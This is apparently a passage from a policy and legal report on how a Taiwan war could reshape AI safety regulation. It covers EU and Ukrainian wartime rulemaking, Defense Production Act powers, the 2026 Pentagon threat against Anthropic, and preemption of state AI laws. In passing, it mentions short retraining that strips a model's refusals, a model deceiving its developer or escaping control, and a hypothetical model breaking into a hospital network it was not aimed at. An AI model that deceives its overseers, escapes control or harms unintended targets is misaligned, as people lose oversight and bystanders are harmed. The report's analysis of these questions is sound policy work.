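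State governments responded to the Hugging Face break-in. California did the most, with two audit laws and the proposals of Newsom's experts. Illinois's law was not a response to the break-in, because Governor Pritzker had signed it days earlier.

### Since October

The administration has begun adding details to the accord. On 3 December its AI task force met the six companies, which agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The dates come from a White House statement summarized in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. Companies face no penalty for missing them.

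If the companies keep to the timetable, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires its first audit. But the accord lets a company change auditor, narrow the audit or leave, while the state attorney general can fine a company that breaks the Illinois law. The accord may still help legislators, because it gives them a list of duties that the six companies have already accepted, much as the 1996 pathogen rules gave Congress something to extend.

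The incoming Democratic majority improves the prospects of a bill like Warner's, and Cruz will lose his chairmanship in January. But ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, and there will be only 56 Democratic senators. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes if every senator voted.

### How a Taiwan war would change the odds

A war could cause the kind of shock that the 2026 incidents did not. Suppose that in the first week of a blockade, Chinese hackers stole an American model and used it to shut down the port of Los Angeles. AI would be the weapon in an attack on Americans, and the demand for rules on who may hold such a model would resemble the demand for pathogen controls in 2002. The closest equivalents to those controls would be registration of the most capable models, background checks on employees, and tighter security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that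 a thief would need to copy.

Such rules also wouldn't slow production. Guarding a data center or checking an engineer's background takes no computing time from a military project, but Warner's 45 days of access before release could keep a new model from the Navy for six weeks. Congress would probably exempt military releases or drop the waiting period. Limits on training larger models would fare worst, because they would look like rationing shells.

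Officials would choose from existing proposals, several of which would already suit a war. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) analyzed how the federal government could respond to AI emergencies, including a foreign actor's theft of a powerful model's weights. They recommended a hotline staffed by specialists, regular interviews with developers' employees, inspectors stationed inside the companies, and a dedicated AI emergency unit. They also found that agencies' responsibilities needed to be divided more clearly. Since then, the June order has given the NSA a leading role, which the agency could expand quickly in a war. Inspectors would do more for safety than almost anything in current federal policy, but under an intelligence agency they would look first for spies and cyber risks. They might care little whether a model deceived its own developer, unless it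 did so on a military task.

Whether a wartime safety rule helps after the war would depend as much on its legal form as on its content. The pathogen program has no expiry date, and staff at two permanent agencies run it. The chemical program began as a temporary clause in a spending bill, and one senator's objection was eventually enough to end it. A wartime AI rule would most likely also start as a temporary clause in a defense or emergency spending bill. Expiry dates help to bring emergency surveillance under control, but here they would work against safety advocates, who would have to win the vote again after the fear had passed.

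## European regulation after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

The European Union has kept making and amending laws since Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. EU members have supported Ukraine without fighting, which makes Europe the closest example of rich democracies regulating during a large war between other countries. Energy prices, farmers' protests and worry about Europe's economic competitiveness also influenced EU policy in these years. The reasons officials gave for each change help to separate these influences from the war's.

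### Rules that the EU loosened or dropped

The EU relaxed rules for farmers first. To receive their full EU subsidies, many farmers had to leave part of their land fallow, partly as a refuge for wildlife. On 23 March 2022 the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, allowed member states to waive this duty so that farmers could grow food and animal feed on the land. The preamble to its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/484* (2022) gives the invasion and a surge in commodity prices as the reasons.

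In July the Commission proposed suspending both the fallow-land duty and a new duty to rotate crops for 2023. The European Commission (2022) estimated that this would return 1.5 million hectares to production. According to S&P Global (2022), farm ministers and the European Parliament had asked for the measure, while environmentalists warned that it would damage nature and have little effect on markets. Agence Europe's *Fallows and crop rotation, publication on 28 July of legislative act* (2022) reports that the Commission adopted the measure despite reluctance among its members, notably Vice-President Frans Timmermans.

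The EU's requirement that farmers leave some land fallow, which it had first waived because of the war, never fully returned. In early 2024, when grain prices were well below their 2022 peak, farmers blocked roads in several countries, and the Commission drafted another waiver. That spring, in response to the protests, the EU permanently dropped the requirement and offered farmers payments for leaving land fallow instead.

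The EU also sped up permits for energy projects. In December 2022 national governments adopted a temporary regulation under an emergency power in the EU treaties that did not require Parliament's consent. It gave authorities three months to decide on permits for most solar panels on buildings and required them to presume that renewable energy served an overriding public interest when they weighed it against environmental objections. In 2023 the EU wrote similar rules into its permanent renewable energy law. Governments said they wanted to replace Russian gas and bring down prices. Gas prices had begun to climb in 2021, but Russia's wartime supply cuts pushed them much higher, so the war and energy prices were largely a single cause of the faster permits.

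The war had less to do with the EU's retreat on pesticides. In June 2022, four months after the invasion, the Commission proposed a law to halve pesticide use by 2030. That December, national governments asked for a further study, partly because of the war's effect on food supplies. Parliament rejected the law in November 2023, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced its withdrawal on 6 February 2024. e-mc2.gr's *EU Commission chief to withdraw the contested pesticide regulation* reports that she told Parliament the proposal had become a "symbol of polarisation" and that governments were making no progress on it either.

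The Brussels Times' *Farmer protests* notes that her announcement followed a week of demonstrations. The war contributed indirectly to the protests, because farmers' complaints included cheap imports from Ukraine, whose exports the EU had freed from tariffs to help the Ukrainian economy. The Commission's next farm plan, from February 2025, set no binding target for pesticides, according to Trio (2025).

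The war's influence is clearest in the Defence Readiness Omnibus, a package of changes to the rules for arms makers that the Commission proposed in June 2025. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal on its last part in June 2026. Authorities would have 42 working days to decide on permits for defense projects, and projects would be approved automatically if they missed the deadline, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU agrees to accelerate defence industrial base ramp-up and simplify defence procurement*. Defense Commissioner Andrius Kubilius said that such permits had taken up to four years.

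Lawmakers kept some limits. The deal lets countries exempt defense work from environmental and chemical rules only when they can justify it, EUbusiness reports. But The Good Lobby (2026), a civil-society group, thinks the easier licensing for moving arms between EU countries will weaken democratic oversight.

### Rules that the EU tightened

On 1 March 2022 EU governments banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in the EU, on television or online. They argued that the outlets' propaganda supported the invasion and threatened public order and security. Media regulation is mostly a national matter in Europe, so the governments imposed the ban as a sanction. An EU court upheld it in July.

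Three weeks after the ban, the Commission asked member states for a lasting power over online platforms in a crisis, as Bertuzzi (2022), in *DSA*, reported. It became Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission's original proposal had included only a voluntary crisis protocol, and DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach* (2023) attributes the late addition to the invasion. Under the article's text, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA*, the Commission can act on the recommendation of a board of national regulators. It may require very large platforms to:

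- assess whether their services contribute significantly to a serious threat;
- take specific and proportionate measures to reduce that contribution.

Civil-society groups objected when the war was only weeks old. Access Now's *Civil society to EU* warned that the proposal could allow far-reaching restrictions on free expression. The final text limits any measure to three months, with one possible extension. It is unclear how much the groups contributed to this limit, but they could openly oppose a wartime power. It would be harder to criticize a government's own military during a war that government was fighting.

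The EU also strengthened its cybersecurity laws. The NIS2 directive, which makes companies in essential sectors manage cyber risks and report serious incidents, passed in December 2022. But the Commission had proposed it two years earlier, so the invasion can at most have added urgency. The war played a larger role in the Cyber Solidarity Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2023 to help countries detect and respond to major attacks. The Cyber Resilience Act set security requirements for software and connected devices but exempted products made only for defense or national security.

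### The AI Act and its delays

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, ten months before the invasion. The act became stricter for developers of the most capable models after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew lawmakers' attention to general-purpose AI models. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models because they feared the rules would hurt their own AI companies, but negotiators reached a deal that December. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are broadly equivalent to those in SB 53, although developers report mostly to the Commission and not to the public.

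Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that companies or governments supply or use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. This exclusion predates the war, since the 2021 proposal already left out systems with purely military uses. Member states later widened the wording, but they already had a reason to do so before the war, because the EU treaties leave national security to them. The word "exclusively" matters more for frontier AI, because a developer can't escape the law just by signing a defense contract if its model also serves ordinary customers. The model stays under the act for its civilian uses.

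The EU's retreat on AI came later and covered only part of the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It mainly postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, which make or influence important decisions about people or keep products safe. The table uses the new dates from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

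| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on some uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

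The law firm Steptoe (2026) confirms that the omnibus did not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

The official reasons for the delay are administrative. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) says that technical standards were late, countries were slow to set up the authorities and procedures for checking AI systems, and compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. It also says that the changes should not reduce the level of protection.

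The omnibus was part of a wider campaign to make Europe more competitive. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned the Commission in a report that Europe was falling behind the United States in technology and that regulation was partly to blame. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. Companies and the Trump administration were also pressing for lighter rules. The war contributed indirectly, since Draghi counted the loss of cheap Russian gas among Europe's economic problems. But the US economy had been growing faster than Europe's for years before 2022, and the delay in the standards had little to do with Ukraine. The AI Act would probably have faced similar delays without the war.

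### Ukraine's own AI rules

Ukraine is a harder test, because it has been under martial law since the day of the invasion. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024) set out a plan for two to three years of voluntary measures, including codes of conduct, advice, and a "sandbox" where companies could test products against future rules with expert help. Ukraine would then adopt a law modeled on the AI Act.

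The ministry argued that national limits on military AI would put Ukraine at a disadvantage against Russia, which would not adopt any, and that only international law could govern such weapons effectively. It left civilian AI unregulated to give companies time to prepare and because it doubted that the state could yet enforce a law. It said effective rules would need a regulator, and that funding for one was "extremely unlikely in times of war". The ministry noted that Britain planned to spend £10 million just on preparing its existing regulators for AI, which Ukraine could not match even in proportion to its size.

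Public opinion does not seem to have been an obstacle. In a Kantar survey that the ministry cites, 45 percent of Ukrainians wanted a law on AI, 14 percent opposed one and 41 percent were undecided.

By 2026, while the war continued, a parliamentary working group of more than 100 people had begun drafting Ukraine's civilian AI law, according to the Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026). 24 Канал's *Украина готовит закон об ИИ* reports that the group drafted 15 articles, which would ban manipulative AI and emotion recognition at work and in schools, and create a digital regulator to supervise general-purpose models. The group planned to finish the full bill by the end of 2026.

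Some Ukrainians want the law to depart further from the European model. An expert in Статус's *Європейські закони про ШІ не підходять Україні* (2026) argues that the EU wrote its rules for peacetime and did not allow for the challenges of war.

Ukraine's main reason to regulate civilian AI is that it wants to join the EU, which requires it to adopt EU law. The ministry expected Ukrainian companies that wanted European customers to follow the AI Act anyway. War can also be an argument for regulation. In November 2026 Ukraine's central bank and securities regulator agreed on a draft law for the cryptocurrency market. An expert on illicit finance quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian authorities agree on landmark bill regulating crypto market* said an unregulated market was "a real risk" because Russian money was moving through it. The bill would also bring Ukraine into line with EU rules,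 so the war was only part of the explanation.

Military AI in Ukraine still has almost no specific rules and is receiving more support. A government resolution of April 2026 created a procedure for buying new defense products and testing them in combat, according to Asters (2026), a Ukrainian law firm. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's draft *Operational Plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028* includes a special fund for defense AI, a shared store of military data and an AI system to help commanders make decisions. Its safeguards on the military use of AI are a working group on ethics and law, which would write recommendations, and ethics training for commanders and operators.

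### What Europe suggests for a Taiwan war

If the EU again supported a distant ally without fighting, it would probably loosen rules that obstructed production of whatever the war had made scarce. Grain and energy were scarce in 2022, but a Taiwan war would make chips scarce, so the permit rules for chip factories would be an obvious target. The EU would be less likely to loosen the rules for general-purpose AI models, because suspending them would not produce any chips. The rules for high-risk AI systems would be easier to postpone again, especially if war broke out shortly before December 2027. Companies would not yet be complying with them, and officials could cite the recent postponement as a precedent.

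America's Asian allies would face more danger. Japan hosts American bases that China might attack, so its government could be in a position closer to Ukraine's. Japan's 2025 AI law imposes no penalties, and South Korea's, in force since January 2026, exempts AI used only for defense or national security, so neither government would have much reason to weaken its law for military purposes if attacked. Both would have a strong reason to postpone new civilian rules, though they have far more money for regulators than Ukraine does.

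The European analogy is weaker for the United States, even if the country stayed out of the fighting. The AI Act's strictest rules apply mostly to American developers, so Europeans can enforce them without restraining many of their own companies. The US government would be deciding whether to restrain companies it regarded as national assets. The EU also has no president who commands an army. Its institutions took eight months to pass the omnibus, while an American president could issue an emergency order in a day.

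If American forces fought, officials would probably argue, as Ukraine's ministry does, that the enemy would not limit its own AI. The ministry could apply this argument only to defense because it treated military AI as a separate sector. American officials could more easily extend it to civilian safety rules because frontier models have both military and civilian uses. Legislators could guard against this by copying the AI Act's word "exclusively" into any wartime exemption, so that civilian versions of a model stayed under the law.

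Illinois's audit requirement is the American rule most like the high-risk duties that the EU postponed. It has not taken effect either, and if there were a shortage of qualified auditors, the legislature could cite it as a technical reason for delay without mentioning the war.

European law could also limit the effect of an American suspension of AI safety rules. American developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe must comply with the AI Act whatever Congress or the president does, so they would have to keep assessing risks for the Commission even if SB 53 lapsed. This protection would be weaker if Washington classified the test results or pressed the EU to relax its rules in exchange for military support against Russia.

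## Emergency powers over AI developers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) and several other laws already give the American president emergency powers over private companies, so he would not have to wait for Congress if he wanted an AI developer's help in a Taiwan war. These laws are the strongest support for the premise that the executive could set safety rules aside. But a president could also use some of them to impose safety duties, as Joe Biden did in 2023.

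Harry Truman signed the Defense Production Act (DPA) during the Korean War. Four of its seven titles let the government requisition property, control prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and restrict consumer and real estate loans. Congress let those four expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, and kept Titles I, III and VII.

Presidents have since used the DPA for much besides war. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush used it to keep electricity and gas flowing to California's utilities, and Biden used it during a shortage of baby formula in 2022 (AP, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026). In the libertarian Cato Institute's *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties now use it as a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. A president who used it in a Taiwan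 war would be using it for its original purpose, war.

### What the Act allows

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies to act. The government mostly uses this power to issue priority orders, also called rated orders. A federal agency marks a contract with a rating, and the company must fill that contract before its unrated ones. The company also passes the rating on to its suppliers. If a developer ran short of computing capacity during a blockade, a rated order from the Navy would put the Navy's use of a model ahead of use by banks and software firms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, considers this power well established, and agencies already use it to buy software.

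Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract it would rather refuse, and allocate materials, services and facilities. During the Korean War the government allocated aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. Presidents have hardly used this power since, so its limits are uncertain. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that he cannot otherwise meet defense needs without causing significant hardship. If a war stopped TSMC's shipments, advanced chips would easily meet this test. Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

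Title III lets the government expand production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Defense Department has also used Title III to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which mines rare earth elements. In a Taiwan war, American chip and packaging plants would be the obvious recipients of this money. Companies don't have to take it, so Title III threatens safety rules less than Title I does. The government could even make better protection of model weights a condition of a loan.

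Title VII contains three provisions that matter for AI:

- **Information gathering.** Officials can require companies to hand over information that they need to administer the Act. They must keep most of it confidential.
- **Voluntary agreements (section 708).** Competing companies may cooperate under government supervision and, if someone sues them under antitrust law, cite the agreement in their defense.
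- **The liability shield (section 707).** Nobody is liable for damages or penalties that result from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

President Trump invoked voluntary agreements for munitions in June 2026, after the Iran war had drawn attention to shrinking American stockpiles (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). The plan had been in development for nine months, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. A similar agreement among AI developers might therefore come too late for a short war. AI developers may want the antitrust protection of such an agreement anyway. In September, senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption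 to defense bill*).

The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the DPA's liability shield, section 707, gives a company a defense in court but no right to repayment. The case arose from the Vietnam War, when the government used the DPA to make chemical companies supply the herbicide Agent Orange. Veterans sued the companies, which settled and then unsuccessfully sought reimbursement from the government. An AI developer that settled a claim over a wartime model would likewise bear the cost itself unless its contract said otherwise.

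### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Defense Production Act (DPA) expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. In December 2025 Congress extended the Act to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding law then moved that date to 11 December, according to the text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law at the start of September. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump used Title III on 22 October to support oil production, which he could hardly have done if the Act had lapsed. The Act was therefore still in force in early December 2026, but was due to expire within days.

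A lapse of the Defense Production Act would not protect developers for long. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders* explains that agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse but can arguably still place rated orders under some existing ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that Sections 707 and 708 never expire. The Act also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and President George H. W. Bush based priority orders on other statutes throughout the Gulf War. If China blockaded Taiwan during a lapse, Congress would probably renew the Act within days and be reluctant to add limits to it.

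Congress has considered limiting these powers in peacetime. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for the DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, which would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031. The bill would let the president use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It would raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technologies, including AI, to study how they affect national defense. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

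The emergency condition would restrain a president more in peacetime than in a Taiwan war, when he could meet it by declaring an emergency. Limits specific to AI, such as a ban on using Title I to remove a model's safeguards, would restrain him more. Democrats may propose such limits once they control Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee that handles the Act, said Congress had not written it to help the administration "extort American companies".

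### How presidents have used the Act for and against safety

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the government's power to collect information under Title VII of the Defense Production Act to make developers report on safety. It applied to companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold SB 53 later adopted. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model cause harm. The Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

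A president can demand safety information from developers without a new statute, as Biden did by executive order in 2023. In a war, officials could send such demands within days, perhaps asking whether a model could help attack American power stations. But the reports would stay confidential, so they would not replace the public reporting that state laws require. A power to gather information also probably would not let officials order a company to fix what its tests had found. Republicans called the 2023 reporting rules overreach, and Trump ended them before any court had ruled on them.

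In April 2020, Trump used the Defense Production Act in the opposite way, to keep meat plants running during COVID-19 outbreaks. Thousands of workers had caught the virus, and some of the largest plants had closed, in several cases because state or local health officials had ordered or urged it. On 28 April, Trump signed an order that declared meat and poultry scarce and critical under Title I and let Agriculture Secretary Sonny Perdue take steps to keep plants running under federal health guidance. In the order, Trump complained that some states' actions might go beyond that guidance. In early May, Perdue wrote to governors and companies that closed plants should reopen, and warned that he might take further action under the Act. Most of the closed plants reopened within weeks, although Perdue had issued no formal orders.

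The order later gave Tyson Foods less protection in court. Families of workers who had died after catching COVID-19 at its plants in Iowa and Texas sued in state courts. Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court, arguing that it had acted under federal officers' direction. One federal appeals court rejected this argument in December 2021 and another in July 2022. Much of the conduct in the lawsuits came before Trump's order, and the judges held that federal encouragement to keep producing did not amount to federal direction. The rulings settled only where the families could sue and left open whether a binding order under the Act would have overridden a state's safety rules.

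The table gives hypothetical uses of each power during a Taiwan war.

| Power | Use that would support AI safety | Use that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Give government testers first access to a new model | Send a new model to the military before its tests end |
| Allocation | Reserve computing capacity for safety tests | Move capacity from safety research to military work |
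| Financing | Pay developers to protect model weights better | Pay for faster development with no safety conditions |
| Information gathering | Require confidential reports on dangerous abilities | Ask only about military usefulness |
| Voluntary agreements | Let developers agree to delay a dangerous model | Let developers agree to drop limits on military use |

The harmful uses of priority orders and allocation seem more likely in a war, because the Defense Department would place many of the orders and want results quickly. Information gathering is the power most likely to help, since officials would want to know what the models could do and the reports would not cause delays.

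### The 2026 threat against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, whose contract barred the military from using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon never carried out the threat, so no court has ruled on whether the Act would have allowed it. The Pentagon punished the company in another way, which a later section describes. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University's policy institute, told AP that the government had never used the Act to compel a company to make a product it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

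Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says the Pentagon could have demanded either that Anthropic provide the existing Claude without the contract's limits or that it retrain Claude to remove limits built into the model. He thinks the government would have a better case for the first demand.

#### New terms for an existing model

The government could argue that Claude without the contractual limits is the same product, because Anthropic would supply the same model and weights under different terms. The allocation power supports this argument because it lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he finds necessary. Anthropic could reply that the government would be demanding a new product, because the limits are part of the service it sells and it offers no customer Claude without them.

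The reply matters because it is unclear whether the Act can force a company to supply something it doesn't already make. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who reports that federal agencies have claimed this power but thinks the law "ought to" say so clearly if Congress intended it. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, its regulations let companies refuse a rated order if they don't supply the item or the buyer won't meet their regular terms of sale. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which judges doubt that Congress gave the executive vast powers in vague language, would also help Anthropic.

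Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the question, told Rozenshtein's readers that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government. A war would strengthen the government's case, because judges would more readily accept that a condition was necessary for national defense.

#### Forced retraining

A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, explain in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that developers build safety into a model during training, when they teach it what to refuse and how to respond to attempts to manipulate it. The lawyers argue that removing this training would produce a fundamentally different system, whose behavior could be unpredictable when soldiers used it to choose targets.

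Their argument may overstate the difference. Short additional training has removed refusals from openly released models while leaving them useful for most tasks. Lee and colleagues also report that Anthropic had already built Claude Gov, a version for national security work with fewer restrictions than the civilian Claude. The government could say that Anthropic already tailors models to its needs, so another version would not be a new kind of product, and that the Act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology.

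The closest precedent for a demand to build something new is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to order this, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work, whereas the DPA expressly lets the president compel companies. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the government would have a stronger case against Anthropic than the FBI had against Apple, but that courts might still refuse.

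#### The First Amendment

Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining would violate its First Amendment right to free speech. If choosing how a model answers is like editing a newspaper, an order to remove the model's limits would make the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, although several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

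The government could answer the First Amendment argument by saying that it wanted a tool for its own use and wasn't making Anthropic tell the public anything. In 2006 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Congress could withhold federal money from universities whose law schools kept out military recruiters, partly because nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for the schools'. Nobody would mistake a classified targeting system for Anthropic's opinion either. The government's answer is weaker if the company's engineers must write the principles the model is trained on. The First Amendment argument would also give Anthropic little protection against an order that changed only the contract, because the model would stay the same.

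#### Why a threat may be enough

A company that received a formal order would probably obey under protest, because refusal could be a crime, and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. Judges weigh the public interest when deciding such requests. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits that lower courts had placed on Navy sonar training to protect whales, largely because of the importance of military readiness. In the first week of a blockade, a judge would have even more reason to leave an order in place until a full hearing.

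The government might not need to issue an order. Baker observes that simply having a power available can give officials enough leverage to get what they want through consultation. When Hegseth made his threat, other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for at least unclassified work. Like the meat plants in 2020, developers might comply before anyone had tested the law. The effect of emergency powers on safety would then be hard to measure, because no order or ruling would record what a company had given up.

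### Other emergency powers and their limits

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency to gain access to special powers in many other laws. He must name the powers he is using and renew the declaration each year. Congress can end the emergency by joint resolution, but he can veto the resolution.

One law the president can use after declaring an emergency is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It lets him block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, if the threat comes largely from abroad. He could use it to stop Chinese companies from using American AI models, or to make cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models. It would be a weak basis for ordering an American developer to work for the Navy. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in February 2026, when it struck down the tariffs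 Trump had imposed under it.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of wire communication facilities if he proclaims a war or threat of war involving the United States. Whether it covers the internet, or the connections to a data center, is disputed. A president might cite it to disconnect an AI model that had escaped its developer's control, but lawyers could spend days arguing over whether it applied. A bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous AI models in an emergency would provide a clearer power. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored it, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

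The main constitutional limit comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a Supreme Court case from the Korean War. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The DPA then let the government requisition property, but the government's lawyers considered the procedure too slow, so Truman relied on his general powers as president. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that he could not take the mills without authority from Congress.

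Courts still use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized what he does, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. An ordinary rated order for an existing model would fall in the first category, because Title I authorizes it. Seizing a whole AI company would be much harder to justify, since Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953. But the Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. Congress wrote that law with factories in mind, and it is unclear how it would apply to a model.

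*Youngstown* could also be used against a president who tried to suspend state AI laws by proclamation. Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants during strikes in 1947, which counted against Truman when he seized the steel mills in 1952. The Senate likewise removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a bill in 2025, so a president who imposed one himself would have trouble claiming that Congress had agreed.

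### A priority order in the first week of a blockade

Suppose China blockades Taiwan in March 2027. Four days later, the Navy sends a California developer a rated order for its newest, unreleased model. The Navy wants the model within five days to search for flaws in Chinese port software. In its published safety plan, the developer promised to test every new model for dangerous cyber skills for two weeks before giving it to any outside customer, and SB 53 requires the developer to follow that plan.

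The developer might first argue that it doesn't have to accept the order. Companies ordinarily have ten working days to answer even the most urgent type of rated order, although some emergency orders shorten this to hours. The developer could refuse because it doesn't yet supply the model, but the Commerce Department could overrule the refusal. The regulation doesn't list breaking a state law as a ground for refusal. A company that cannot deliver on time must offer the earliest date it can meet, so the developer could offer delivery in two weeks. Navy officials would probably reply that the developer could deliver sooner and was choosing to run tests first.

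SB 53 might not prevent a developer from shortening its safety tests and sending the model to the Navy. The law lets a developer change its safety plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the published explanation could be redacted. No legal duty would be overridden, but the public would lose the protection that the original plan promised.

A direct conflict is more likely over reporting. Suppose the Navy's order forbids the developer to discuss the work with anyone outside the federal government, and the model then breaks into a hospital network that was not among its targets. If this counts as a critical safety incident, SB 53 requires the developer to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, which the order forbids. SB 53's exception for federal contracts would lift the state duty for that incident, but the developer would still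 have to report incidents in its civilian business.

The answer could differ if the president used an allocation order, which is not a contract, or if the developer also had to report under a state law with no exception for federal contracts. A court would then have to decide whether federal law overrode the state law under the preemption rules in the next section.

In practice, the developer's lawyers would decide within hours, probably after a call with the Navy. California's attorney general could not challenge the decision until he learned of it, which might take months if the order were secret. If he sued, the developer could cite section 707 as a defense against the fine. It would also have a stronger case than Tyson had for being heard in federal court, because it would have an actual order.

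Section 707 would cover only what resulted from complying with the order. If the Navy asked for the model in five days and the developer skipped tests it had time to run, the section might not cover the skipped tests. Careful lawyers would therefore ask the Navy to state in writing which safety steps to drop, and an officer might hesitate to sign that. Before a war, state legislators could add another check by requiring any developer that relied on the federal contract exception to notify the attorney general under seal within a few days. The state would then at least know which of its rules had stopped applying, and the notice would not delay the Navy.

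## National security as a ground for overriding state AI laws

A secret Navy order during a blockade might forbid a developer from making a report that California requires. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. This is called preemption. Since 2025 President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have also tried to preempt state AI laws wholesale, partly on national security grounds. As of early December 2026, none of these attempts had overridden a frontier AI safety law.

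### How federal law displaces state law

Express preemption occurs when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Judges then decide how much the wording covers. The federal law on meat inspection, for example, bars states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on the sale of certain pork because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses.

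Under conflict preemption, a federal law can override a state law even if Congress did not say so. This happens if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals. For example, a developer could not obey both a state law that required an incident report and a valid federal order that forbade the report.

Field preemption applies if Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room. Nuclear safety is the best-known example. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants, although California could still refuse new plants on economic grounds. No federal statute regulates frontier AI in comparable detail, so a field preemption challenge to state AI laws would probably fail today. If Congress created a wartime licensing system for AI models, a court could find that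 the system displaced state safety rules even if the statute didn't mention them.

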